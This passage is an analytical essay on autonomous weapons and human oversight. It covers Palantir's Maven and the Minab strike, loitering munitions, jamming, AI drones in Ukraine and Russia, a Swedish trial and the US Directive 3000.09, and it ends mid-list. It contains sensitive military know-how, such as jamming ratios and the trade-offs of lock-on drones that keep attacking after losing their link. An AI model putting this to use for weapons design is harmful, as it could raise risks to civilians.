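The American counterpart is Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies. It shows satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and uses AI to help find possible targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike in that war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

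The deaths and the use of Maven in the campaign are well established, but the cause of the strike is not. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

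Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If Anthropic can't find out, its engineers can't correct any fault there may have been.

Palantir's statement and the officials' account could both be true. If someone had entered the building as a military site years earlier, software that displayed the entry accurately would have worked as designed. Two important details are not public: whether the screen also showed when anyone had last confirmed the building's use, and whether the people who approved the strike had to look at that date.

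The pace of the campaign is only weak evidence of how carefully officers reviewed each target. One officer approving 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, while 20 officers sharing them would have almost half an hour. Planners may also have examined many of the targets long before the war. That would have given them more time to study each building, but also made it more likely that the building's use had changed by the time of the attack. A console could block approval of any building until someone had confirmed its current use within, say, the past week. This would slow a campaign of this size considerably, and planners would have to decide in advance which targets could wait.

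## Weapons that cannot be corrected after launch

Operators lose control of some weapons at launch and of others when the radio link fails. From then on, the attack depends on what people knew and set beforehand, and on how the weapon reacts to whatever it meets. A commander who doubts an old record can have someone recheck it before a strike, but once the weapon has left and no longer accepts orders, rechecking the record can't change the attack.

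### How the gap grows

Ship guns such as Phalanx have raised far fewer objections than newer autonomous weapons. In *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) attribute this to the guns' fixed position, the crew beside them who can switch them off, and a simple target profile of projectiles in the sky. A loitering munition flies away from its crew, sometimes for hours, so the crew can predict much less about where and when it will strike.

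The commander in the farming district can study the valley before launching a drone, but can't know which vehicles will arrive afterwards. A rough estimate of how many of these newcomers the drone will mistake for launchers is

M = A × r × T × p

where A is the search area in square kilometres, r is the number of new vehicles that appear in each square kilometre per hour, T is the flight time in hours, and p is the share of those vehicles that fit the target profile without being launchers.

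Suppose three new vehicles appear in each square kilometre per hour. If the drone searches 4 square kilometres for forty minutes, and 1% of other vehicles fit the profile, the expected number of false matches, M, is 4 × 3 × 2/3 × 0.01 = 0.08, or about one every twelve missions. If the commander allows a search of 100 square kilometres for nine hours, with a looser profile that 5% of other vehicles fit, M rises to 135. A drone with one missile can hit at most one of these vehicles, but it could easily meet one before it finds the launcher.

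The figures are invented, and the formula assumes steady traffic and a drone that detects everything. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. Area and time are easier to control than p, because a commander can measure them with a map and a clock, while only tests in similar terrain can establish p.

The profile may also change between missions. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a Swedish software company's account of its own drone system, explains that ground stations can retrain the recognition software on what each battalion has seen, merge the results, and send the new version to whole swarms without manual intervention. This should help against new camouflage, but an officer who has learned what the drone mistakes for a launcher may be wrong about it after an update. Kayser and Pletsch want users to understand what might trigger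 an attack, as a driver understands what the pedals do without knowing how the engine works. Users can't keep that understanding if updates change the trigger without their knowledge.

An abort function lets the operator account for people who enter the target area after launch. The time between the last possible correction and impact matters because the operator has to predict what will happen at the target in that time. This is only ten seconds if the operator can see the target and abort until ten seconds before impact, but it is the whole flight if the weapon has no abort function.

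### Three designs compared

The Israeli munition Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and searches for radars. It can attack radars whose location was unknown at launch, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026).

Harpy's target profile, a type of radar signal, is narrow. A grain truck doesn't transmit radar signals, so Harpy is much less likely to mistake one for a target than a drone that relies on shape and heat is. But a radar on the roof of an apartment block may transmit the same signal as one on an empty hill, so the profile helps with distinction but not with proportionality. Because the crew can't recall the munition, they have to judge proportionality at launch for the whole search area.

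The second design adds a video link and a way to call off the attack. According to the Danish company Nordic Wing, whose claims Nordic Defence Sector reports, its Raptor munition receives a picture and a position from a reconnaissance drone, and an operator confirms the target before the Raptor locks on. The company says the Raptor destroys itself in the air if it can't find its target, runs low on power, suffers a critical failure or loses its radio uplink for a prolonged period. According to Army Technology, a one-way attack drone that Sweden has bought has a remote self-destruct function. An operator can use it to abort the attack as long as the command can reach the drone.

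The protection a self-destruct rule gives depends on how long the link must be lost before the munition destroys itself. If the timer runs for thirty seconds and the final dive takes ten, a munition that loses its link at the start of the dive will hit its target before the timer expires. The rule then prevents a lost munition from wandering for an hour, but not an attack that goes wrong during the final dive. Engineers could shorten the timer during the dive, but brief interruptions would then cause some munitions to self-destruct.

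In the third design, a pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then keeps the drone pointed at the target. The press feature *Ukranian Drones* describes drones that, once locked on, can chase and strike a target with no further human involvement. Auterion, an American company, supplied such guidance for attacks on Russian tanks that carried powerful jammers. Resilience Media reports that these drones could finish their attacks after losing all communication with their operators.

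Under the American definition, a drone like this is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The pilot usually saw the target less than a minute before impact, so the situation has little time to change. But the pilot cannot check the target again just before impact, which can matter a great deal if soldiers climb out of the vehicle with their hands up.

| | Harpy | Munition with video link and abort | Drone that locks on |
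|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the individual target | The munition | The operator | The pilot |
| What that choice rests on | A radar signal | A recent picture | A live picture |
| Last chance to correct | Launch, if nobody can recall it | Shortly before impact, while the link works | Lock-on, if jamming then cuts the link |
| Time without correction | Up to hours | Seconds | Seconds to a minute or so |
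| Effect of jamming the link | Almost none | The operator can't abort | The attack continues |

The third design can become more like the first if the drone loses sight of its target. Scaleout's software stores the target's last known position, flies there, and resumes the pursuit once it detects the target again with enough confidence. Suppose a launcher drives behind a barn and a grain truck comes out the other side. If the software mistakes the truck for the launcher, the drone attacks an object that no pilot chose. Scaleout adds that the system can respond without an operator to a higher-priority target that comes into view. The pilot's approval of the first target would not cover this new one. To keep the choice with the pilot, engineers would have to make the drone break off when it loses its target, or limit how far and how long it can search.

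### Why jamming favours this architecture, and what the alternatives cost

A radio signal weakens roughly with the square of distance. For similar antennas and an unobstructed path, the strength of a jammer's signal at the drone, relative to the operator's, is

J/S = (P<sub>j</sub> / P<sub>o</sub>) × (d<sub>o</sub> / d<sub>j</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where P<sub>j</sub> and P<sub>o</sub> are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and d<sub>j</sub> and d<sub>o</sub> are their distances from the drone. Suppose both transmit with equal power and the operator is 10 kilometres away. When the drone is 1 kilometre from a tank that carries a jammer, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger than the operator's. At 100 metres it is 10,000 times stronger. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the final approach, when the camera finally shows the target clearly.

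Onboard guidance avoids this problem cheaply. The small computers investigators have found in Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars. A drone that finishes its own attack also needs a less skilled pilot, and one that transmits nothing gives the enemy no signal to detect. In an interview with TechRadar, Andreas Hellander, who runs Scaleout, argues for designing systems to work when disconnected instead of assuming better connections. The physics supports his argument, though his company sells software for this purpose.

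The alternatives keep a person involved for longer, at some cost:

- *A fibre-optic cable* that unwinds behind the drone is immune to radio jamming, and both armies in Ukraine use it. The drone has to carry the spool, which leaves less weight for explosives, and the cable can snag or break. Its length also limits the range.
- *A relay drone* brings the operator's signal closer. In the example above, a relay 1 kilometre from the attacking drone, transmitting with the same power as the jammer, would reduce the ratio from 100 to 1. The force then has to buy and protect a second aircraft.
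- *Approval before the jammed zone* requires a link only until the attack begins. British companies tested a swarm of eight quadcopters in Wales that found their own targets and waited for a person's go-ahead, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). The target must be recognisable from a distance, and whatever happens after the go-ahead may go unseen.
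- *Breaking off* when the link fails costs attacks.

Suppose pilots send drones against 100 targets, and jamming cuts the link to 70 of the drones in the final thirty seconds. Suppose also that in 2% of attacks, something happens in that time that would make the pilot stop. If the 70 drones finish anyway, they carry out an average of 1.4 attacks that a pilot would have called off. If they break off, the force avoids those 1.4 attacks but loses 68.6 that the pilot would have continued, or 49 for each one avoided. Against tanks in open country, most commanders would let the drones finish. On a road that refugees are using, the pilot might want to stop one attack in five, and breaking off would then lose only four valid attacks for each one avoided.

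Now suppose that the drones also choose their own targets and choose wrongly one time in ten. Ten of every 100 attacks will be wrongful from this error alone, and the force gains no extra attacks as long as its pilots can see the target area before the link fails. Jamming close to the target is therefore a good reason to let a drone finish an attack that a pilot has chosen, but a poor reason to let software choose the target. A commander who wants software to choose needs another reason, such as jamming along the whole route, targets beyond radio range, or a shortage of pilots.

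### What is known about Ukraine

According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, both armies widely use machine vision to lock onto a target after an operator has chosen it, and until 2026 this was the technology's only large-scale use in attacks. Ukraine is buying more of it. In September 2026, its defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed group that supports military technology, announced trials of automatic final guidance against moving ground targets. *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Шподарева, 2026) reports that six of the seven manufacturers passed and were recommended for procurement.

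Ukraine's interceptor drones divide the work similarly. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described a combat test in the Kharkiv region in which an operator selected an incoming Russian Shahed drone on a screen and launched an interceptor with one click. InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) quotes his claim that the technology automates 95% of the interception. That percentage is a poor measure of human oversight, since the remaining 5% includes the choice of target. Shaheds are uncrewed, so the main danger is to friendly aircraft and anyone beneath the debris.

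Swarmer's software for groups of drones leaves more decisions to the drones. According to The Decoder, a person marks the area and authorises the attack, and the drones then coordinate which one will strike and when. The operator therefore doesn't know how long after authorisation the bomb will fall. A few minutes may make little difference over a trench that both sides watch constantly, but they could matter over a road.

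The best-documented case of software choosing the final target is Russian. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of the drone that killed them and of other drones of the same type, a small winged model called Molniya. Meduza lists what they found:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator.
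- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Each drone contained a Jetson Orin minicomputer, made by the American chip company Nvidia. The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and held images of the terrain for navigation.
- The code, according to the Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

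The investigators concluded that a person had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software picked out something like a propane tank. The missing antenna strongly suggests that nobody could have stopped the drone by radio. It doesn't establish that software chose the target, because a drone that simply flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The code is better evidence of that, but it comes from one side in the war. Reporters from The New York Times saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the fatal one. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the chips the best proof yet that Russia is experimenting with AI. Russia has therefore quite likely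 used drones that choose their own final targets, though it is somewhat less certain that this drone did.

The drone missed the tanks and hit a wall. Digi.no attributes the three deaths to its debris, while Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, writes that it exploded and killed people sheltering nearby. Either way, the software doesn't seem to have identified people as a target. It was probably steering the drone toward the kind of object its programmers intended, at a place a person had selected. A pilot with a video link might have seen the people and turned the drone away, but the ability to abort an attack only helps if the operator is willing to use it. A force that sends waves of drones at a city and programs one of them to attack a petrol station may not have wanted to.

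Controlling components offers little protection. Ruberry (2026) points out in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia's minicomputer is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that Ukraine had once sent quadcopters to the front line, where they switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked any target they found in a set area. Human-piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers there, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The press reported his claim in June 2026, but Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the test to two years earlier.

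Nobody seems to have watched the deaths, so Kokhanovskyy's claim that the drones killed the soldiers is an inference from the bodies. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. If it happened as he describes, it used about the broadest target profile possible. A drone that attacks anything in an area would also attack a wounded soldier, a medic or a farmer who has come back for his animals, so the only safeguard was the commander's belief that no such people were there.

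Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to change its rules, which Small Wars Journal summarises as a ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. The ban presumably covers the choice of target. It can't cover all use of AI at that stage, since the defence ministry is recommending final-guidance modules for purchase. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers were still insisting in October 2026 that people decide on lethal force.

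Fedorov's statements are hard to reconcile with that position. By the end of July, after leaving office, he was saying that Ukraine's armed forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza describes these tests as attacks and adds that nobody had reported any deaths from them by late August. A test against a real enemy exposes the people nearby to the same danger as any other attack, although Ukraine could argue that testing a weapon differs from fielding it.

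### The Swedish trial

A more controlled demonstration took place in January 2026 at a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, but drew press attention only in September. A small drone flew over snow, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had started the mission and set its limits. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but never intervened, according to InternetUA. The drone relied on "a human-drawn map", according to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

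Scaleout, which supplied the software, reports a temperature of −18 °C and fog that made recognition harder for the software. Its account names a different aircraft from the press reports, and lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as target types, but no engineering vehicles. Perhaps the engineering vehicle stood in for one of these, or the accounts describe different flights. In combat, a drone trained to recognise three types of vehicle would be making a mistake if it struck a fourth.

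A boundary on a map limits where a weapon can attack if it covers the weapon's strikes as well as its flight. This was a strong safeguard at Karlskoga because the organisers of a test range can control who is inside. If a commander draws a similar boundary around part of the farming district, it protects the neighbouring village but not the people working in the fields inside it.

Inside the boundary, the software selects what to attack. Scaleout's system scores every detected object with a weighted formula based on its type, how often the drone has seen it, and the software's confidence. In an invented example, the score is 0.6 times military value plus 0.4 times confidence. A radar vehicle with a value of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.68. A possible launcher with a value of 1 and a confidence of 0.55 scores 0.82, so the drone attacks the object it is less likely to have identified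 correctly. Changing the boundary would not prevent this, but engineers can prevent it by requiring a minimum confidence for any attack, whatever the object's value.

Even enforcing the boundary depends partly on identifying the target correctly. Scaleout's drone estimates distance from a single camera by comparing an object's apparent size with the known size of that type of vehicle. If it mistakes an 8-metre truck for a 12-metre launcher, it overestimates the distance by half. A truck 400 metres away, and 100 metres short of the permitted area, would appear to be 600 metres away and 100 metres inside the area. The error shrinks as the drone approaches, so the software could catch it by checking the boundary again just before the strike. If it checks only when it selects the target, the drone will attack a truck outside the permitted area.

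Scaleout reports that repeated sightings brought its position estimates to within one or two metres of the target, but that accuracy applies to vehicles the software had identified correctly. One successful strike is also very little evidence of how often the system would choose the wrong vehicle in farm traffic. As a safeguard, a pilot stayed connected throughout the trial at Karlskoga, whereas Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises full autonomy without continuous radio links.

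## The argument that design decides oversight, and the objections

The drone at Karlskoga had a pilot who could have stopped it, and most people would consider the same drone more dangerous without one. The reasoning behind that judgment has four premises:

1. Oversight of an attack is meaningful only if a responsible person can know what the attack will do, judge it and change it.
2. A weapon's affordances and control architecture set an upper limit on all three.
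3. Training and orders cannot raise that limit.
4. Less oversight means more risk of wrongful attacks.

If all four premises are true, design helps to determine risk, and a ministry that buys a weapon nobody can stop cannot make up for that flaw with a better manual. But each premise has serious critics and needs some revision.

### Control before launch

Nathan Wood (2026), who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that no one has to be able to intervene during an attack. In Wood's view, control belongs in what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", in which people write a weapon's rules, rather than the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out.

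One example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this keeps it away from building sites and sends it over farmland only at night, when tanks may be in the fields but farmers probably aren't. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must never strike.

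Requiring the three sensors to agree may help less than it seems. Suppose each sensor mistakes one bulldozer in ten for a tank. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong about only one in a thousand. But bulldozers are large, loud and heavy, so one that triggers the first sensor will probably trigger the others, and the combined error rate could be close to one in ten. Wood's suggestion of adding a camera is better, because tanks and bulldozers look different.

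Wood's conditions are that commanders act in good faith, know the weapon's weaknesses, and set narrow limits on area and time, and that the weapon does not go on learning in the field. Wood calls a weapon used this way "will-extending", since it carries out what a person has decided, and contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, above all decision support software whose users defer to its recommendations. On this view, an officer who approves whatever the software proposes has less control than a commander who carefully plans an attack that nobody can stop. That is plausible, because people readily follow a machine's advice, but the comparison is between careless approval and careful planning. A commander who plans carefully and can also stop the attack has more control than either.

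Wood is right that the first premise is too strong if "change" means change during the attack. Requiring direct control over every attack would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades with few objections.

But Wood's own idea of control is too weak to replace it. Wood holds that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though criminally, and that a commander who knowingly risks hitting a bulldozer still controls the weapon when it hits one. We can use this idea to assign blame, but not to determine whether anyone could have found out that the object was a bulldozer in time to spare its driver.

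### The artillery shell

Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell either, and Wood considers it absurd to conclude that they have never had meaningful control. Just Security's *Defining Meaningful Human Control* similarly argues that a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range still has meaningful control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide and never sees the target.

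In both cases, a person picks the target. A gunner who shells a launcher at the edge of a field needs to know only about that spot over the next minute or so. Suppose, as before, that three new vehicles appear in each square kilometre per hour. If the shell flies for one minute and is dangerous within 50 metres, an average of 0.0004 vehicles will arrive within that radius during the flight, or one for every 2,500 shells. The earlier drone, which searches 4 square kilometres for forty minutes, meets an average of 0.08 new vehicles that it mistakes for launchers, or about 200 times as many. Its commander also has to know what is already in the search area, which is about 500 times as large as the area the shell endangers.

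These are differences of degree, and tighter limits can remove them. A drone that searched 0.4 square kilometres for two minutes would match the shell's figure for new arrivals. Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the distance and time between release and impact grow, so little disagreement remains on this point.

Another difference remains no matter how tight the limits are. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks. Attackers must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the law permits an attack on that kind of object, and confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they assessed. The duty concerns the particular object, so attackers who have established that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still establish that this vehicle is a launcher and not a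 lorry.

Gunners who choose their own target can complete all four tasks before firing. A Harpy crew can complete only the legal classification, by deciding that hostile radars are lawful targets and setting how close a match must be. The munition does at least part of the rest, including selecting a particular radar. Its manufacturer says it also breaks off the attack automatically if the radar stops transmitting, a change its crew can't respond to.

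Sari also concludes that nobody can finish assessing proportionality until the weapon has chosen a target, because expected civilian harm depends on what is near it. This is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that users must judge every possible strike before activation. A commander could try to resolve this by judging the worst case. If a strike at the most sensitive point in the area would be acceptable, so would a strike anywhere else in it. That works over open sea, but not where a radar might be on the roof of an apartment block.

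The first premise still holds if it refers to the last moment when a person can change the attack, before or after launch. At that moment, the person must know enough to judge everything the weapon might strike. A gunner can meet this standard because the shell will land on one known spot a minute later. The crew of a ship's gun can meet it on an empty sea, where almost anything fast and incoming is a missile. The commander of a drone that searches farmland for nine hours can't meet it, even in good faith.

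### Command in place of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command" for machines that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. Its "advance control directive" is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. The control directive would describe a weapon's abilities and vulnerabilities, the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. Commanders would prepare it with lawyers and engineers, using simulations that slow down fast engagements and speed up long patrols.

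The simulations may be the most useful part, because a commander who has watched the software sort launchers from trucks five hundred times will know its typical mistakes better than one who has only read about them.

However, Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Extensive evidence shows that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition can change quickly and in ways that nobody discussed. Devitt answers that engineers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine will not depart from what its commander authorised. But a doctor can notice that a directive doesn't fit the patient's new illness and telephone the family, whereas a weapon without a communications link will follow its directive even when it no longer fits the situation.

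*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) bases the idea on mission command, a practice with Prussian roots in which commanders state a purpose and limits and let subordinates choose the method. Its example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the one partly covered by trees. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises, and must notify the commander with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. It repeats the orders back and sets off. When a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, its message to the commander doesn't arrive. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves partway through.

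This is a good outcome for an ambulance, but for a weapon it would mean that a limit stops applying when the link fails, which is when the limit matters most. Software in an armed drone should not treat the commander's wish to destroy a launcher as permission to follow it across a boundary. Engineers would have to separate the limits that the machine may relax from those it may not.

The commander in the story also relies on affordances: a comparison of routes, triggers for reports, the repeated orders, and limits against which the vehicle checks its progress. Hepworth and colleagues list two-way communication among their main design requirements, and they accept that the mutual trust on which mission command depends does not extend to machines. A commander can expect a lieutenant to understand unstated limits, but can rely on a machine only for limits that its software can represent and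 enforce. Command therefore still depends on affordances, though they differ from those needed for moment-to-moment control, and many are needed earlier.

### Control across an organisation

Merel Ekelhof objects to the narrow focus on an operator and a weapon, and in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) asks what meaningful human control amounts to in actual operations. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018) describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian damage and a recommended weapon. The pilot flies within range, the bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses the switch. Satellite signals guide the bomb to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the target or assesses whether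 the attack is lawful.

Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already examined the compound, though oversight in the cockpit alone is poor. Ekelhof concludes that one should ask whether the military organisation has meaningful control, not just whether the pilot does. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* extends the question to a weapon's designers and to the campaign planner who authorised its use in a region.

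The objection defeats any version of the second premise that considers only the operator's console. The upper limit on oversight depends on what everyone in the chain can see and change, including analysts at headquarters. But the staff's work controls the F-16's attack only because the compound stays in place and the bomb flies to the coordinates they chose. Like the Dutch "wider loop", their work would give them little control over a target that a weapon found during the mission.

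Sari's account of NATO procedure shows the same weakness more clearly. Staff approve a target as it appears in a file, sometimes weeks before the attack. Just before the attack, someone must make a "positive identification", which confirms that the actual object is the target in the file. If a weapon takes over that step, all the earlier work depends on how well its sensors match the object to the category in the file, and adding legal staff at headquarters would not improve that match.

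Ingvild Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that decades of routine weapons design and use have already shaped what states regard as enough human control, whatever diplomats write. From the 1960s, states worried that crews could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so designers automated more and more of the work. Operators stayed in or on the loop, but their job shrank to supervision, as it did for Patriot crews. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems that Bode wrote with Tom Watts, concludes that this practice makes a reduced role for operators seem normal and appropriate. The study looks most closely at four systems involved in failures, so it can't show how often operators supervise such weapons well.

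Bode's history supports the claim that design limits oversight, but it also implies that design resulted partly from states' demand for speed. Engineers met that demand, and the weapons they built helped set expectations for later ones. The institution using a weapon may also make the decisive choice about oversight. The manufacturer STM advertised its Kargu-2 loitering munition as having both autonomous and manual modes. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it autonomously the year before. STM denied that it works this way and said that an operator performs every mission. If the munition does have both modes, the army using it decides whether anyone has to approve an attack.

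Commanders can choose only among the options engineers have built, though. Rafael, which makes the SPICE-250 guided bomb, says the user's policy should determine whether the bomb may attack something else when it can't find its assigned target. An air force could forbid this, provided the bomb has a setting that enforces the ban. The second premise therefore holds for the weapon and the targeting organisation together. Institutions make many of the important choices, and design can fix them for the decades a weapon stays in service.

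### What training and orders can change

The third premise is false as it stands, because a control architecture includes things that commanders can alter. They can switch a weapon from veto to approval mode if it has both, put a second officer at the console, or place an observer with a radio near the field. Each change raises the limit on oversight without an engineer's help. The premise is true only of what a crew can't alter, such as a missile without a receiver, a camera too coarse to distinguish a launcher from a truck, or a default that nobody in the field can change.

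There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. An upper limit affects what happens only if people come close to it. If *D* is the most oversight that the design allows and *P* is the most that the crew's skill, training and orders allow, the oversight that an attack actually receives is roughly the smaller of the two:

O = min(D, P)

Suppose a drone gives its officer thirty seconds to veto an attack, and the communications link uses up twenty of them. An officer who needs fifteen seconds to check a target can't do it in the remaining ten. Training that cuts the check to eight seconds makes a considered veto possible, because *P* was smaller than *D*. If the link used up all thirty seconds, *D* would be zero and the same training wouldn't help.

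A better veto button would not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down, because the crew's training taught them to fire early. Anyone who blames design for a wrongful attack has to show that the crew used the chance the design gave them to intervene, or that the design kept them from using it.

That last possibility means *D* and *P* are not fully independent. A console that leaves its operator idle for hours makes that person less capable, as does a screen that never shows why a target might be wrong. Training can counteract some of this, but it can't give the operator evidence that the system never collected.

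### Does human judgment lower the risk?

The remaining premise, that less oversight means more risk, assumes that people prevent more harm than they cause. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case in which they didn't. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

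Ramos nevertheless argues that people should keep the decision to kill, which is surprising because human judgment failed here despite good equipment and several reports that agreed. The reports may not have been independent, since snipers who have heard that the enemy is near are more likely to see people as enemies. Ramos concedes that software able to combine the sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. The incident is therefore better evidence for giving a human decision-maker a second check based on different information than for trusting human judgment alone.

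Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Accepting responsibility matters for accountability and helps an army learn from a mistake, but it came too late to protect the two wounded men. Wood would add that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can accept responsibility in the same way.

Ramos's main argument is that AI computes and does not judge. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers infer which from context and behaviour. This describes the difficulty of the task well, but only error rates for both, measured in the same kind of street, could show whether soldiers or software make fewer mistakes. If software mistook fewer children for bombers than exhausted soldiers did, using it would lower that risk, whether or not it "judges" anything.

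Airspace is simple only while identification systems work and few friendly or civilian aircraft are in it. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean and structured airspace. But the Tornado was in structured airspace, and the failures Bode analyses include the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

A short calculation shows when a supervisor helps. Let *e* be the share of a weapon's proposed attacks that are wrongful, *h* the share of those that the supervisor stops, and *f* the share of rightful attacks that the supervisor stops by mistake or delays too long. *W* is the harm a wrongful attack does, and *L* is the harm that results from losing a rightful one. The supervisor reduces expected harm if

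e × h × W > (1 − e) × f × L

Suppose the supervisor stops 80% of wrongful attacks but also prevents 10% of rightful ones. The error rates for the table's first two cases are invented. The third rate comes from Hawley's count for the Patriot missile system in 2003, when two of eleven American engagements hit friendly aircraft.

| Situation | Wrongful share of proposed attacks | A supervisor reduces harm if a wrongful attack is worse than a lost rightful one by a factor of more than |
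|---|---|---|
| Missile defence on an empty sea | 0.1% | 125 |
| Drone searching a farming district | 5% | 2.4 |
| Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | 18% | 0.6 |

On the empty sea, a missile that gets through might kill dozens of sailors, so a supervisor who hesitates one time in ten probably leads to more deaths. In the farming district, where the launcher may still be there tomorrow, supervision is clearly worthwhile. The Patriot figure is based on only eleven engagements. The calculation also treats errors as independent, so it undervalues a person who can stop a faulty weapon after its first strike.

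The fourth premise, that less oversight means more risk, is therefore true when the weapon is wrong fairly often, supervisors catch enough of its errors, and waiting does little harm. Those conditions hold for most searches over inhabited land, but not for every missile defence.

Design affects every term on the left of the inequality. Better target recognition lowers *e*, a clearer display raises *h*, and a smaller warhead lowers *W*. Engineers can reduce risk without improving oversight by lowering *e* or *W*, and for a gun that defends a ship this may be the better use of money. For a drone that hunts vehicles among farms, nobody can know *e* with much confidence before the drone is in use. That is a reason to spend on giving the supervisor a better view of the target and a link that lets the supervisor act on it.

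## What military policy and international talks require of design

A clear view of the target and a reliable communications link cost money, so manufacturers mostly supply them when a buyer or a law requires them. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets some requirements of this kind. States spent three years at the UN trying to agree on requirements of their own.

### The American directive

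Directive 3000.09 requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It must give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules help operators see what the weapon is doing and stop it. They do less to help operators check a target, because "status" need not include the sensor evidence. For example, a console could accurately report "engaging object 3" without showing the operator that object 3 is a grain truck.

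The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input before continuing. The first version of the directive, from 2012, also had a specific rule for lost links. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact must not attack targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. The general rule is looser because it depends on the commander's intentions, not on whether the link works. A drone that nobody can reach could still comply if its commander intended it to keep hunting launchers under jamming.

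Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials in addition to the ordinary weapons review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The first approval is probably more useful for oversight, since engineers can still easily add a receiver or lengthen a countdown at that stage. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both approvals for urgent military need.

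Four groups of weapons skip the senior review, though not the design rules:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
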